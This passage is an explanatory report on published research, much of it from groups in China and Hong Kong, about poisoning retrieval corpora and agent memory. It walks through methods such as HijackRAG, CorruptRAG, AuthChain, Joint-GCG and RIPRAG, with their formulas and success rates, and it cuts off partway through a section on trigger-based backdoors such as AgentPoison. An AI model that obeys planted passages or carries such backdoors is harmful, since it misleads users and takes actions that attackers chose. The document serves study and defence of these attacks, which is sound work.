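# Poisoning of retrieval knowledge bases and agent memory in Chinese research

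## How retrieval and agent memory work, and what it means to poison them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a searchable document collection before it answers a question. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or incomplete on specialised subjects. An operator can add a company's manuals or this week's news to the collection, and the model can use them the same day without retraining. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the method in 2020. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use forms of it.

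An outsider who gets a false text into the collection can also change an answer without altering the model, provided the search component returns that text. Security researchers call this poisoning, and they have extended the idea to the notes that AI agents save for later use. Research groups in mainland China and Hong Kong have published many attacks of both kinds. The research began in the United States with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which reported that five planted passages among millions could usually determine the answer to a chosen question.

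### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, a step called chunking. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey led from Zhengzhou, note that large chunks blur the central point of a text while small ones break up its meaning. For one experiment, Zou and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. After chunking, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The indexed passages make up the corpus, or knowledge base.

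When a question arrives, an embedding model converts it in the same way, and the retriever measures how close each passage lies to it. One common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Another is cosine similarity, which divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors so that only their direction counts. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step roughly as follows:

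R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for every passage Dᵢ in the corpus D

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model and σ is the similarity measure. "Top-k" retrieval keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and experiments often set k to five. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with the top candidates more closely and reorders them.

Finally, the system puts the question, the top-k passages and some standing instructions into one prompt, and the generator (the language model) writes the answer. The generator receives only those k passages, so if k is five, the passage ranked sixth has no effect on the answer. The basic ranking measures only resemblance to the question, so a false passage that matches the question closely can outrank a true one that matches it loosely.

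### Memory that the agent writes

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Many agents keep a long-term memory that outlasts the current session. Reading from this memory is much like RAG. In their paper on the AgentPoison attack, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), from four US universities, describe the memory as a set of pairs, each containing a past request and its solution. When a new request comes in, the system finds the pairs with the most similar requests and adds them to the prompt as worked examples, which the model uses to choose its next action.

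A person or a web crawler fills a document corpus, whereas an agent can fill its own memory, selecting from what it has read and done. For example, an electronic health records agent tested by Chen and colleagues starts with four stored experiences and adds others as it works. (The researchers added 700 experiences from successful runs, because almost every attack they tried did well against such a small memory.) Because an agent can write to its own memory, an outsider may be able to poison it without access to the database, by leading the agent to read and save something misleading. When the agent retrieves the false note in a later session, the note looks like the agent's own experience.

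AgentPoison skips that step by assuming that the attacker has partial access to the store and can insert records directly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats documents and memory as one "knowledge substrate". This works for reading, where the two behave alike, but it hides the agent's role in deciding what enters memory.

### What counts as poisoning

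Corpus poisoning means adding or altering passages in a corpus so that the system gives answers the attacker wants. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store text that misleads it in later sessions. Some harm can occur during retrieval, before the generator receives any text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document that resembles the question can push legitimate evidence out of the top-k results.

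Poisoning of training data is an older and different attack. It changes the examples a model learns from, so the damage ends up in the parameters. The attacker has to reach the data before training, which Zou and colleagues consider difficult when the operator uses a model or retriever released by a company such as Meta or Google. Corpus poisoning does not change the parameters, and an operator who finds the bad passage can delete it. The term "data poisoning" can be ambiguous, since Mu and colleagues use it for attacks on the knowledge base.

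Indirect prompt injection is more similar to poisoning because it also places text where a model will read it, but the text carries an instruction instead of false evidence. For example, a poisoned passage about a medicine would state a wrong dose as fact, while an injected passage would instruct the model to ignore the question and do something else. Tran and colleagues also distinguish the two by the planted document's function. The US standards body NIST treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class of attack on generative AI, according to an OECD summary.

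The distinction matters most for defence, because a filter that detects commands inside retrieved text will miss a false sentence that is written in the style of an encyclopedia and contains no command. Xu and colleagues warn that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

*HijackRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Zhejiang University, describes an attack with features of both knowledge poisoning and prompt injection. As in knowledge poisoning, the attacker inserts passages into the corpus for chosen questions. But the passages contain explicit instructions rather than false evidence, and the main test counts a success when the system prints a fixed phrase unrelated to the question. Xu and colleagues classify the attack as knowledge poisoning because they sort attacks by the first point at which the attacker acts. It would be prompt injection if they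 sorted by what the planted text does. Both labels are defensible, but a reader comparing success rates needs to know which kind of text produced them.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question and a wrong target answer in advance. Zou and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and the Illinois Institute of Technology, reasoned that a planted passage must meet two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the passage ranks among the top-k for the target question. The *generation condition* is that it leads the model to the target answer, which the researchers check by giving the model that passage alone as context. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but supply no answer. Each planted passage therefore has two parts, one for each condition.

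Formally, the attacker has M target questions Q₁ to Q_M, with target answers R₁ to R_M, and a clean corpus D. The task is to find the set Γ of planted passages that maximises

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, Top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted passages added. The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer matches the target and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer. The Top-k term sets the retrieval condition, and the match with Rᵢ sets the generation condition. Solving the problem directly would be very hard, so the researchers used a heuristic that handles the two conditions separately.

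Their main experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, planted five passages in the corpus for each, and had the system retrieve five texts per question. The attacker could not read the corpus or query either the retriever or the generator, Google's PaLM 2. The attack succeeded on 97% of the questions, though the five passages planted for each made up only about two in every million texts. On two larger corpora, of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the success rates were 99% and 91%.

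Passages built only for retrieval were retrieved every time but succeeded on 3% of the Natural Questions targets. Passages that contained only the false answer succeeded on 69%, because the retriever returned fewer than half of them. On the 5.2-million-text corpus, the false answer alone succeeded every time, so the text written for retrieval is not always needed. Planted instructions, the researchers' version of prompt injection, succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets.

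Several features of the set-up favour the attacker. With five planted passages and five places to fill, the false texts usually took up the entire context and left the model no contrary evidence. Zou and colleagues also varied the mix on Natural Questions:

| Planted passages among the five retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

A single planted passage alongside four clean ones still succeeded about half the time, which is perhaps the more worrying figure. Retrieving more text helped, but with 50 passages in the context, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions for the 5.2-million-text corpus.

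The scoring also slightly overstated the success rate. The researchers counted a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response, including one response that placed the false claim in an alternate universe and then gave the true answer. When they read the responses themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

Other users would have noticed very little. The system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed.

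### What a published success rate leaves out

All of these percentages start from a corpus that already contains the planted text. Zou and colleagues say plainly that they assume the attacker can insert it, and they name Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and insiders as possible routes. The attacker in HijackRAG cannot read the corpus or query the model either, but can add passages to it. For the full chance of success, the missing step has to go back in:

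P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved given written) × P(adopted given retrieved)

A text is "written" if it has entered the store and is still there when the question comes, "retrieved" if it reaches the top-k, and "adopted" if the answer follows it. A typical attack success rate measures retrieval and adoption together, while the probability that the text was written is implicitly treated as 1.

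In an example with invented numbers, an attacker publishes a misleading product page, hoping that a shopping assistant will index it. If the page has a 10% chance of entering the index, a 60% chance of reaching the top-k once indexed, and a 50% chance of determining the answer once retrieved, the attack succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%. A laboratory test that starts with the page already in the index would measure a 30% success rate for the same attack. If the attacker were a supplier whose uploads the assistant accepts 90% of the time, the success rate would be 27%.

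An attacker can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. Ten independent tries at 10% each would get at least one page indexed about 65% of the time and raise the overall chance of success to roughly 20%. But the tries are probably not independent, because a filter that rejects the first page will probably reject near copies of it too.

The factors also affect one another. If a check on incoming documents admits only one of five planted passages, that passage also becomes less effective because it has to compete with clean evidence. In the PoisonedRAG figures, the attack's success rate drops from 100% to 48%.

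Readers also cannot always multiply the rates that a paper gives for separate stages. Chen and colleagues report three averages for AgentPoison: 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the harmful action given retrieval, and 62.6% for the final effect on the agent's surroundings, such as a collision. The product of the first two is about 48%, well below the third. This can happen because the retrieval figure counts only cases in which every retrieved example was planted, so an attack can fail that test and still do damage. The final effect is also a different event from the harmful action.

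Some attacks require control of more than the knowledge base. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) combines planted passages with text appended to the user's question, so the attacker must control both channels. The paper acknowledges that strict checks on where corpus updates come from would reduce what the attacker can do.

Most attacks depend on P(written), but there has been little research on defences that lower it at the point of entry. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies published between May 2020 and April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly propose attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval. Of the 56 that mainly propose defences, four focus on the integrity and origin of the stored knowledge.

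### Which teams count as Chinese

In this report, a Chinese group is a team whose lead institution is in mainland China or Hong Kong. HijackRAG comes from such a group, since all its authors list Zhejiang University as their affiliation. So does the survey by Xu and colleagues, who are at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison are American under this definition, regardless of their authors' surnames.

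The rule is convenient but rather crude. "Lead institution" can mean the first author's or the corresponding author's. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, for example, has a first author in Ho Chi Minh City and a corresponding author at Pennsylvania State University. Teams that span China and the West raise the same difficulty, and for them the useful fact is that they are mixed. An affiliation also records only where people worked when they wrote the paper, not who paid for the research or where the authors trained.

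A Chinese address on a paper is no evidence about the risk to Chinese-language corpora or Chinese products. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested HijackRAG on the same three English-language question sets that Zou and colleagues had used.

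## Passages planted to produce a chosen answer or opinion

Most of the later Chinese attacks use the same three English question sets as PoisonedRAG. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS-MARCO contains Bing searches with a corpus of web passages. Researchers usually pick 100 questions from each set and assign each one a wrong target answer. One percentage point of success is about one question, so a gap of two or three points between attacks means little.

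The attacks in these papers differ mainly in which requirement they are designed to avoid, such as planting five passages for each question or knowing which retriever the target uses.

### HijackRAG: instructions that arrive through retrieval

An instruction written for a chatbot rarely resembles a user's question, so a retriever is unlikely to return it. Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University designed HijackRAG to overcome this weakness of ordinary prompt injection. Each planted text has three parts: one resembles the target question, one draws the model away from the question's topic, and one tells the model what to output.

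The researchers planted five texts per question, retrieved five, and used Llama 3 8B as the generator. The attack succeeded on 91% of the targets from Natural Questions, 97% from HotpotQA and 90% from MS-MARCO. A prompt-injection baseline they adapted for retrieval succeeded on 60%, 31% and 61%, respectively. Success on Natural Questions fell to 23% when they removed the diverting part of the text, and to zero when they removed the part that resembles the question, because the retriever then never returned the text.

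Those figures are for a black-box attacker, who has no access to the retriever's parameters. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can calculate how each change of wording would alter the similarity score, yet the white-box version did worse, at 80%, 81% and 84%. The retriever already returned almost every planted text, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers suspect that the word swaps made the texts less natural and so less effective on the generator.

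The black-box label needs a caveat because the published procedure ranks candidate texts with the retriever's own encoders, so an attacker would need a copy of the embedding model or a close substitute. Substitutes seem to work fairly well, since texts prepared for one retriever had success rates of 63% to 94% when used against another.

As with PoisonedRAG, the planted texts could fill the whole context. The researchers therefore raised k, the number of texts retrieved, to 10 so that clean text could be included. The attack's success rate with Llama 3 fell from 91% to 69% on Natural Questions, from 97% to 87% on HotpotQA and from 90% to 84% on MS-MARCO. Judging by the retrieval scores, nearly all the planted texts still reached the model and filled half of its context.

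HijackRAG then raised k in steps to 50, where five planted texts can make up at most a tenth of the context. The paper describes the success rate as "relatively stable" but shows it only in a graph, without exact numbers. PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped to 41% in a similar test on HotpotQA. A long context may weaken a planted instruction less than a planted false fact, because the instruction does not have to outweigh contrary evidence. The comparison is loose, though, since HijackRAG's main test only requires the model to produce a fixed phrase and does not measure whether it would accept a false claim.

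### CorruptRAG: one text that explains the evidence away

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and gives an operator more to find. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also considered it unrealistic in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They work at Nankai University, with co-authors in Guilin and at two US universities. They checked 50 Natural Questions items and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber the real evidence. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question.

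A single planted text has to compete with passages that support the correct answer. CorruptRAG therefore tries to make the correct answer look outdated and the target answer look current, on the theory that language models tend to trust recent information. One version of the attack fills in a template. Another has a language model rewrite the filled-in template as ordinary prose, so that the false claim might also affect related questions.

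The attacker cannot read the corpus or see any model's parameters, but must know the correct answer to discredit it. The researchers suggest asking the system for it beforehand, which fits poorly with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the language model directly. This hardly matters for public facts, which the attacker can look up.

With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and every attack limited to one text, the template version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 97% of targets in Natural Questions, 98% in HotpotQA and 92% in MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG reached 69%, 83% and 69% on the same datasets. Prompt injection came closer, at 85%, 95% and 87%.

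The Nankai researchers tested both attacks against a filter that used a language model to check each retrieved text for explicit instructions and discard any it flagged. With the filter in place, prompt injection succeeded about 6% of the time. CorruptRAG, which plants false statements instead of commands, still succeeded more than 90% of the time because the filter caught at most a tenth of its texts.

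In another test, the researchers added five correct texts for each target question and retrieved ten passages instead of five. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, still limited to one planted text, fell to 14%, 1% and 17% on the three sets. The rate for the template version of CorruptRAG fell to 80%, 74% and 72%. An operator could use this as a defence only if they knew which questions an attacker had chosen. The results suggest, though, that adding correct evidence helps much less when the planted text gives the model a reason to dismiss it.

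### AuthChain: matching the whole question

*One Shot Dominance* (2025), from the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, also limits the attacker to one document. It identifies two model preferences that such a document has to overcome, one for answers that appear in several retrieved documents and one for answers that agree with what the model learned in training. A document that simply copies the question also reads unnaturally.

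The attack, AuthChain, starts with only the question and the target answer. GPT-4 drafts a document that addresses the purpose of the question and covers every entity in it and the relations between them. This coverage matters most for HotpotQA, where a passage about only one part of the question may rank below better matches. A second GPT-4 role checks the coverage and requests revisions, which took 1.3 rounds on average. The final document also attributes the false claim to an authoritative institution and gives it a recent date.

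Averaged over six generators, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of the HotpotQA targets, 81.5% for MS-MARCO and 77.8% for Natural Questions. With one document, PoisonedRAG averaged about 60%, 45% and 56%, and HijackRAG 56%, 36% and 44%. HijackRAG had exceeded 90% in its own paper, probably in large part because it used five texts there. The tests also differed, since HijackRAG had to make the generator give a specific false answer in the AuthChain comparison and a fixed phrase in its own paper.

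A separate experiment isolated the effect of appeals to authority. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval, changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one, and mixed the altered documents with authentic ones. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time. Adding claims of authority to the same altered documents raised this to 46.1%.

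AuthChain was much weaker against systems designed to check what they retrieve. InstructRAG has the model choose an answer by weighing the reasons the documents support, while AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. Across the six generators, the average success rate on HotpotQA fell from 87% to 46% under InstructRAG and to 41% under AstuteRAG. On the other two datasets, AstuteRAG reduced it to about 29%. The paper emphasises that the attack still beat its baselines in most of these tests, but the drop would probably matter more to an operator.

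Ordinary conversation before the target question also made AuthChain less effective. With three related exchanges, its success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO. The researchers suggest that the earlier exchanges may supply evidence for the correct answer.

CorruptRAG and AuthChain look directly comparable, since both papers used GPT-4o, a retriever called Contriever, five retrieved passages and one planted document. Their results for the shared baseline show why they are not:

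| Attack, with GPT-4o and one planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, in the CorruptRAG paper | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| CorruptRAG, prose version | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| PoisonedRAG, in the AuthChain paper | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| AuthChain | 81% | 88% | 84% |

On MS-MARCO, the same baseline scored 61% in one paper and 25% in the other. Part of the gap may come from scoring. The AuthChain paper counted an attack as successful if the exact target answer appeared in the response, while the CorruptRAG paper used a language model to judge whether the response matched. When the Nankai group compared scoring methods using GPT-4o-mini on MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG scored 58% by exact matching, 69% by the language model's judgment, and 73% by human judgment. CorruptRAG's score hardly changed. Exact matching can therefore exaggerate a lead over PoisonedRAG.

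### Joint-GCG: one loss for retrieval and generation

Researchers at the Institute of Software also studied a white-box attacker, who has full access to both the retriever and the generator. Earlier white-box attacks improved a text for each model separately, and an edit that helped with one could hurt with the other. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two aims in a single loss, a number that the attacker tries to minimize. The attacker can also see which passages the system retrieves, and plants one document per question.

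For a question Q, a planted document d and a target answer T, the loss is

L = (1 − α) × 1[d ∈ Top-k(Q)] × L_gen + α × L_ret

L_ret = −cos(E(Q), E(d))

L_gen = −log P(T | Q, Top-k(Q))

L_ret falls as the document's embedding moves closer to the question's. L_gen falls as the generator becomes more likely to produce the target answer from the retrieved passages. The bracket equals 1 if the document is in the top-k and 0 otherwise, so the generation term applies only when the generator receives the document.

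The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much retrieval counts. It depends on a margin m, which is the planted document's similarity score minus that of the best clean passage, divided by the average gap between neighbouring passages in the ranking. In the version that Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI-26 conference,

α = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the planted document scores 0.80, the best clean passage scores 0.74 and the average gap is 0.02. Then m is 3 and α, the weight on retrieval, is about 0.05, so nearly all the effort goes into changing the answer. If the planted document scored 0.72, m would be −1 and α about 0.73, so most of the effort would go into retrieval. The 2025 version reverses the formula, which would give retrieval more weight as the document's lead over the clean passages grew, so the conference version fits the stated purpose better.

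As printed, the loss may also be lower for a document that drops out of the top-k, because the generation term L_gen, which is never negative, no longer applies to it. This does not seem to have caused trouble, since the retriever returned at least 99% of the optimised documents in every main test.

To reduce the loss, the attack repeatedly replaces tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, in a 32-token stretch of the document. It narrows down the candidates using gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the loss. The retriever and the generator split text into different tokens, so their gradients do not line up. The researchers trained a small network on the tokens both models share to translate between the two vocabularies, and they matched the two ways of splitting the text character by character. The training takes about two hours on one graphics processor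 for each pair of models.

Before optimisation, the starting documents from PoisonedRAG succeeded on 27% to 60% of targets, depending on the models and question set. Afterwards they succeeded on 87% to 99%. Joint-GCG's largest gain over a rival method was on Natural Questions with Contriever and Qwen2-7B. It succeeded on 95% of targets, compared with 86% for an earlier method that alternates between the retriever and the generator, and 70% for optimising for the generator alone. On the same questions with Llama 3 and another retriever, BGE, Joint-GCG and the generator-only method tied at 93%.

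The combined gradient, the most elaborate part of the method, contributed little by itself. Removing it but keeping retrieval in the loss lowered success by about one point on average across the six results listed, though the researchers report a drop of two. Removing retrieval from the loss when choosing among candidates lowered success by about three points. The generator-only method, which lacks both, scored about eleven points below the full method. Taking retrieval into account seems to matter more than exactly how the attack does it.

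The attack is much more successful when the attacker can see what the target retrieves. In one experiment, the attacker replaced the real search results with a corpus invented by GPT-4o-mini. With Contriever and Llama 3 on MS-MARCO, the success rate fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for the unoptimised document. With BGE, it fell from 87% to 41%, compared with 31% for the unoptimised document.

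Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the target could optimise documents on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker controls. Their evidence is mixed. Documents optimised for BGE reached the top five in Contriever 96% of the time, but unoptimised documents did so 98% of the time. Documents optimised for Contriever reached the top five in BGE 87% of the time, up from 70%. Documents optimised for Llama 3 succeeded on 41% of targets with Qwen2, up from 27%, and the gain against GPT-4o was about two percentage points.

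SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters 5% of the characters in the text, also reduced the attack's success rate with Contriever and Llama 3 from 94% to 53%, close to the rate without optimisation. However, it lowered the system's accuracy on clean questions from 77% to 72%.

### RIPRAG: learning from the system's replies

Many deployed systems combine several search methods with a reranker, and an outsider cannot calculate a gradient through all of them. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, Zhejiang University, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows only that the target answers questions from a searchable database, but can add documents to it and chat with the system. The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

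A small language model writes a document, the attacker inserts it and asks the target question, and the reply determines the reward. The reward for each document is

R = λ × r_success + (1 − λ) × r_sim

r_success is 1 if the system gives the target answer and 0 if it does not. Early in training almost every attempt fails, so this signal alone would give the writing model nothing to learn from. r_sim supplies partial credit for a document that resembles the question and contains the target answer. It is zero if the target answer is missing, and a cap stops the model from collecting reward by raising similarity indefinitely. The constant λ balances the two terms.

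Drafts for the same question tend to fail or succeed together, which makes it hard to tell which is better. The researchers therefore compare each reward with the average for a batch of questions.

RIPRAG was tested on a simple retriever and on a more complex pipeline that merges the results of two embedding models and reranks them. The table covers the complex pipeline on Natural Questions, with one planted document. The "iterative feedback" baseline also receives feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, but its language model only reads the results and rewrites the document, without any training.

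| Generator | PoisonedRAG | Iterative feedback | RIPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 29% | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 46% | 76% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 39% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23% | not tested | 52% |

The iterative baseline is a fairer comparison for RIPRAG than PoisonedRAG, which receives no feedback. RIPRAG's lead over the iterative baseline ranges from 8 to 58 points. The more complex retrieval pipeline did not reliably protect the generator once the attacker could practise on it. In that pipeline, RIPRAG succeeded on 55% to 100% of targets on HotpotQA and 49% to 87% on MS-MARCO. DeepSeek's model was the hardest to mislead on all three datasets.

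An attacker using RIPRAG needs far less knowledge than one using Joint-GCG, but must write to the live database repeatedly. Each document has to enter the index before the attacker can tell from the system's answer whether it worked. This might be feasible for someone who can edit an open wiki, but feedback would be very slow for someone waiting for a search engine to crawl a web page.

### AdversarialCoT: imitating a chain of thought

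Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They may compare the retrieved documents in these steps, which could make a bare false statement less effective. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdversarialCoT* with Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. A HijackRAG-style prompt succeeded on 65% of the MS-MARCO targets with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning model. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell less, from 58% to 51%.

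This is the later of two studies from the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that imitate a reasoning chain to mislead reasoning models, and it has a co-author at the University of Amsterdam. The attacker first observes how the target organises its reasoning. The researchers found that advanced models often open with a statement that they will review the context, then go through the evidence piece by piece and combine it into a conclusion. The planted document follows the same order but leads to the target answer. Another language model, Kimi K2, reads the target's response and revises the document for up to three rounds. It tries to make the document more relevant if the retriever missed it, or to strengthen the argument if the target rejected it.

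The paper calls this a black-box setting in which the attacker sees only the final output, but it defines that output to include the reasoning and the list of retrieved documents. A service that hid both would give the attacker much less information.

The researchers report retrieval and adoption rates separately. With DeepSeek-R1 on MS-MARCO, the retriever returned 90% of the planted documents, and 74.4% of those led to the target answer, for an overall success rate of 67%. R1's overall rates were 66% on Natural Questions and 75% on HotpotQA. Qwen3 was more vulnerable, with overall rates between 71% and 80%. GLM4.5 was the most resistant, at 52% on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA. The paper lists an overall rate of 59% for GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO, but the two component rates multiply to 52%.

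Most of the gain came from revision, which raised the success rate of the imitated reasoning from 56% to 74% of targets with the R1-trained Qwen model. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 51%. The researchers did not apply the same revision to the baselines, so the final 23-point lead combines the effects of format and feedback.

The format seems to help once the document is retrieved. When the retriever returned the unrevised version, this model gave the chosen answer 75.7% of the time, compared with 51.5% for PoisonedRAG. But the retriever returned that version only 74% of the time, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG, probably because the reasoning phrases made it less similar to the question.

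### When there is no correct answer

The attacks described so far all have a fixed target, such as a wrong date or name, so a script or a reader can check whether the response contains it. Many questions people ask an AI assistant have no single correct answer. For example, a good answer to whether cities should ban cars from their centres might favour a ban, oppose it or take no side.

In HijackRAG, Zhang and colleagues said that their method could extend to opinions, but they left this for future work because open-ended results are hard to score. AuthChain likewise tests only factual questions. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG target opinions by trying to change which side of a dispute the answer favours.

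One way to measure such an attack is to compare the system's stance before and after poisoning. Suppose a judge, a person or a language model, scores each answer as −1 for opposed, 0 for neutral and +1 for in favour. In a hypothetical test of ten questions, the clean system gives ten neutral answers. After poisoning, four answers are in favour and six stay neutral. The attacker has shifted 40% of the answers and moved the average stance by 0.4, but has not reversed any answer from opposed to in favour. The average would also move by 0.4 if two answers went from −1 to +1 and the rest stayed the same, so readers of a paper that reports only the average could not tell the two results apart.

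The comparison also needs a control, because language models can answer the same open question differently even without an attack. Researchers can ask the clean system each question twice and subtract the change they find from the change measured under attack. They also need to check the judge, since it may classify an answer as endorsing a policy when the answer only describes the arguments for it at length.

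An opinion attack does not need false statements. It could succeed by making genuine articles on one side rank above those on the other, so that the generator accurately summarizes a biased selection. Fact-checking each passage would not reveal this. An operator would have to check the balance of all the top-k results, and for many subjects there is no agreement on the right balance.

The attacker still has to influence a retriever that may be hidden. According to Xi and colleagues, Topic-FlipRAG uses gradients from an open-source retriever in place of the target's own. They regard this as an extension of white-box methods and say such attacks become much weaker when the surrogate differs from the real retriever.

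### How stealthy is a single document?

Several of these papers describe a one-document attack as stealthier than one that needs five. Needing fewer documents does help the attacker in some ways. If a moderator accepts half of all submissions, judging each independently, a single document gets in 50% of the time, while all five documents in a set get in only about 3% of the time. Five documents might also form a suspicious cluster of near-identical passages.

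But the limit applies to each question, so an attacker with 100 target questions still plants 100 documents. If those documents share a template, an operator who finds one can search for the rest. CorruptRAG's template version is vulnerable to this. It also openly contradicts the surrounding passages, which a system that compares its sources could detect.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and unnatural text usually scores high. AuthChain's documents averaged 33.4, compared with 69.9 for PoisonedRAG and 381.1 for HijackRAG, so a perplexity filter would be less likely to catch them. Joint-GCG's documents tended to score higher than normal MS-MARCO passages. When their perplexity was kept within the normal range, the attack still succeeded on 73% of targets with Contriever and Qwen2, compared with 49% for the unoptimised text.

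These tests show that a document can pass certain automatic checks, but not that it is stealthy in general. The defences that the CorruptRAG and AuthChain researchers tested act on the question, the retrieved passages or the way the model answers, or they add correct text to the corpus. None screens a new document before it enters the corpus. A wiki editor who checked the source of a claim might reject AuthChain's document because it cites an institution that never made the claim. The AuthChain researchers recommend checking new information against trusted sources before adding it.

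For attacks that learn from feedback, "one document" describes the final state of the corpus and omits earlier attempts. AdversarialCoT allows up to three rounds of revision for each question, and RIPRAG trains its writing model on repeated insertions. Both assume the attacker can add documents, and neither lets the attacker delete existing ones. Unless the system lets contributors withdraw their own submissions, failed drafts would stay in the corpus, where an operator could find them.

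## Backdoors in retrieval that wait for a trigger

PoisonedRAG and the attacks modelled on it require the attacker to choose the questions in advance. A passage planted for the question "Who founded this company?" has little effect when someone asks about the company's prices. A retrieval backdoor can affect questions the attacker has never seen, but it stays inactive until a question contains the trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a kind of grammatical mistake.

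A backdoor has to meet two requirements. Questions with the trigger must retrieve the planted text, and all other questions must get the same results as before the attack. In an agent, the retrieved text must also lead to the action the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues define the goals of AgentPoison as two probabilities, which the attacker tries to maximise over ordinary requests q:

P(harmful action | q with the trigger)

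P(correct action | q without the trigger)

A retrieval backdoor has to make the retriever return the poisoned text when a question contains the trigger, and leave other questions unaffected. A text that the retriever returned for every question would meet the first requirement but fail the second, so an attack's success rate means little without the system's accuracy on clean questions.

PoisonedRAG also barely changed the answers to other questions, but only because each planted passage resembled a single question. A backdoor has to distinguish a question that contains the trigger from the same question without it, a difference of a few characters. Retrievers normally give such similar texts similar embeddings, so the attacker must either find an unusual trigger or change the retriever.

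Many papers describe attacks that do not depend on known questions, but few describe defences against them. In their survey, Xu and colleagues class 31 of 64 attack papers as aiming at unknown future questions or unknown records, compared with two of 56 defence papers. Some of the 31 describe attacks that extract private data rather than backdoors.

### Where the backdoor sits

*AgentPoison* and *Phantom* (2024) both keep the backdoor in the stored records and leave the models unchanged. *Phantom* needs only one planted passage. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains the backdoor into the retriever's weights and plants texts for it to find. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) also trains the retriever but leaves the corpus unchanged. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reaches the retriever indirectly, by altering some of its training examples.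 *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) splits the backdoor between a planted text and the prompt.

| Attack | Adds text to the corpus | Changes the retriever | Controls the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Yes | No, but reads its parameters | No |
| TrojanRAG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whispers in Grammars | Yes | Through its training data | No |
| Backdoor in the Loop | No | Yes | No |
| PR-Attack | Yes | No | Yes |

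### AgentPoison: an empty region of the embedding space

AgentPoison plants records that each pair a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent, with an ordinary request containing the trigger. The trigger is a short string. The attacker searches for one that moves any request containing it into a part of the embedding space where no clean record lies. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they lie there too.

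An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the effect. All the vectors have a length of about 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their coordinates.

| | Clean record 1 (1, 0) | Clean record 2 (0.8, 0.6) | Planted record (−0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.48 |
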